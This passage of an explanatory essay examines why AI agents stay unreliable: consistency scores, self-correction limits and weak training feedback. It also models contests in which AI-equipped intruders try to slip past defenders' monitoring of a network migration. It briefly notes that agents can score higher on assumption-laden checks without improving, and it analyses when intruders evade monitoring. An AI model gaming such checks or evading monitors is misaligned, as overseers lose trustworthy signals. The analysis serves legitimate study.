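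Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that their written plans don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Information can also be lost at each handover. In the database migration, an agent that receives only the Boston records may corrupt the dates if the manager agent didn't pass on that office's date format.

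### The case that some failures will last

An agent can become more successful on average and still be hard to rely on. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks. They had each agent attempt every task five times. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data, and made tools fail.

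Over two years, reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the research questions. The newer models stated more appropriate confidence and broke fewer rules. But on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse. Most models handled the tool failures well, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded.

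Consistency, meaning whether an agent gets the same result each time, stayed low. The researchers measure it as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

where $p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$ and $T$ is the number of tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

This consistency score can fall while an agent gets better. Suppose an old agent always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the others. A new agent still solves the first five every time, and solves each of the others 60% of the time. Average success rises from 50% to 80%, but consistency falls from 1 to 0.52. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored as well as or better than larger ones.

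METR found a similar mixture when it tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Inconsistency may thus occur near the limit of what an agent can do and shift to harder tasks as the agent improves. If so, consistency on a fixed benchmark should rise once agents can solve nearly all of its tasks.

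Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but they point out that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep introducing harder ones. People may likewise give agents harder assignments at work as the agents improve. The researchers conclude that developers need to work on reliability directly, not that it is out of reach.

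The evidence on whether reliability is falling behind is also mixed. METR found that horizons at 80% success grew at about the same pace as those at 50%, and expected the same at higher success rates. But in the rough calculation from OpenAI's internal data, only the 50% horizon grew much.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gives another reason failures might persist. Under Li's Error Depth Hypothesis, stronger models make fewer errors, but the ones that remain are deeper. A weak model makes arithmetic slips, which it can find by checking. A stronger model's errors are more likely to come from misunderstanding the problem, and it repeats the misunderstanding when it checks its work.

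Li gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems each and asked them to correct their wrong answers without outside help:

| | Wrong at first | Corrected in one check | Corrected within three rounds | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17% | 20% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 27% | 68% | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 29% | 61% | 58 |

DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the differences after one check could be due to chance, but the differences after three rounds are too large for that. A stronger model can repair a smaller share of its errors and still fail less often. DeepSeek ended with the fewest wrong answers because it made so few errors to begin with.

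The evidence about depth is weaker. Li had each model classify its own errors, and a model that has misunderstood a problem is a poor judge of what went wrong. DeepSeek's shares for the three types of error, 44%, 33% and 22%, can't come from all 30 of its errors, but they would match four, three and two errors out of nine.

The models' remaining errors also came from different problems. A strong model has already solved the easy problems, so its remaining errors are on harder ones and could be harder to fix even if it were better at fixing any given error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by comparing how models treat errors in their own output with how they treat errors from outside. Most models missed mistakes of their own that they had the knowledge to catch, but they corrected more of them when "Wait" was added after the mistake. The paper concludes that the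 ability to self-correct is present but inactive, in which case training could bring it out. The result gives less reason to expect improvement on errors that come from misunderstanding the problem.

Zhuang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their trials, where rollback removed a larger share of failures for the stronger model than for the weaker one. A program flagged errors in the agents' work, so the Error Depth Hypothesis may matter mainly when agents have to find their own errors.

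Many kinds of work have no such program, which also makes training harder. Chen and colleagues found the same problem across the research they surveyed, where a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. An agent that completes a 1,000-step task once in 100 attempts produces very few successes to learn from, and the final result doesn't show which steps mattered. The training signal is even weaker when the result is a matter of opinion or takes months to arrive.

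Researchers respond by scoring intermediate steps, but someone has to decide what counts as progress. Chen and colleagues warn that training and testing may rest on the same assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, an agent can score higher in both without getting better at the work.

Progress on judgment tasks has continued, though it has been slow to show. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests for AI systems, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but its staff still found none of the designs useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Weak feedback may therefore make progress harder to detect as well as slower.

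### When opponents improve too

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect contests between agents to stay difficult because both sides can use the same models. Unlike the other arguments for lasting limits, this one could hold even if models overcame all their current weaknesses, as long as progress on one side cancels out progress on the other.

In one sense this is true by definition. Chess-style ratings come from wins and losses, so if two players' ratings rise equally, the expected result between them stays the same. But a better model may not raise an attacker's and a defender's ratings by the same amount.

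The earlier retry calculation can illustrate this. Suppose each new generation of models halves both sides' failure rates. The last two columns show the intruder's chance of getting through one step under two assumptions about what the defender can notice:

| Generation | Attempt succeeds | Defender notices | Only failed attempts are visible | All attempts are visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 10% | 71% | 64% |
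| Next | 60% | 55% | 73% | 33% |
| Third | 80% | 78% | 84% | 19% |
| Fourth | 90% | 89% | 91% | 10% |

When an intruder and a defender improve by the same amount, which side benefits depends on what the defender's monitoring covers. If only failed attempts are visible, the intruder's chance of completing ten steps rises from 3.5% to 39%, because a skilled intruder rarely fails and even a very alert defender sees little. If successful attempts are visible too, the chance falls from 1.2% to practically nothing, because being better at each step doesn't help the intruder hide.

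Equal progress can also help one side first and the other later. Suppose a network has 20 weaknesses. The defender finds and repairs each one with probability $f$, and the attacker then finds each remaining one with probability $g$. If these events are independent, the attacker finds at least one way in with probability

$$1-\bigl(1-g(1-f)\bigr)^{20}$$

When both sides find 10% of weaknesses, the attacker has an 85% chance of finding a way in. That chance rises to 99.7% when both find 50%, then falls back to 85% when both find 90% and to 18% when both find 99%. The defender eventually gains because it searches first and, when both sides find nearly every weakness, leaves the attacker almost nothing to find.

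Two copies of the same model, though, would tend to find the same weaknesses and miss the same ones, which helps whoever searches first. A company that repairs every weakness the newest model can find leaves little for an attacker with the same model and budget. It loses that advantage if the attacker gets a newer model first, can pay for a longer search, or strikes before the repairs are finished.

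The environment can matter more than any of these factors. When Balassone and colleagues used the same model on both sides, the attacker always won on one network and never on the other. Giving both sides the same model therefore doesn't guarantee an even contest or a lasting balance.

These examples leave out much of what happens in a real contest, such as deception and changes of method. The study by Rabanser and colleagues doesn't cover these either, because it excluded attacks. A direct test would set every generation of attacker against every generation of defender on the same networks. If newer attackers beat old defenders but did no better against new ones, the gains on each side would be cancelling out.

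Even then, some protections wouldn't depend on who had the better model. The company moving its customer records could keep a backup on a disconnected disk in a locked room. The former contractor could still use a better model to ruin the migration, but not to destroy that backup.
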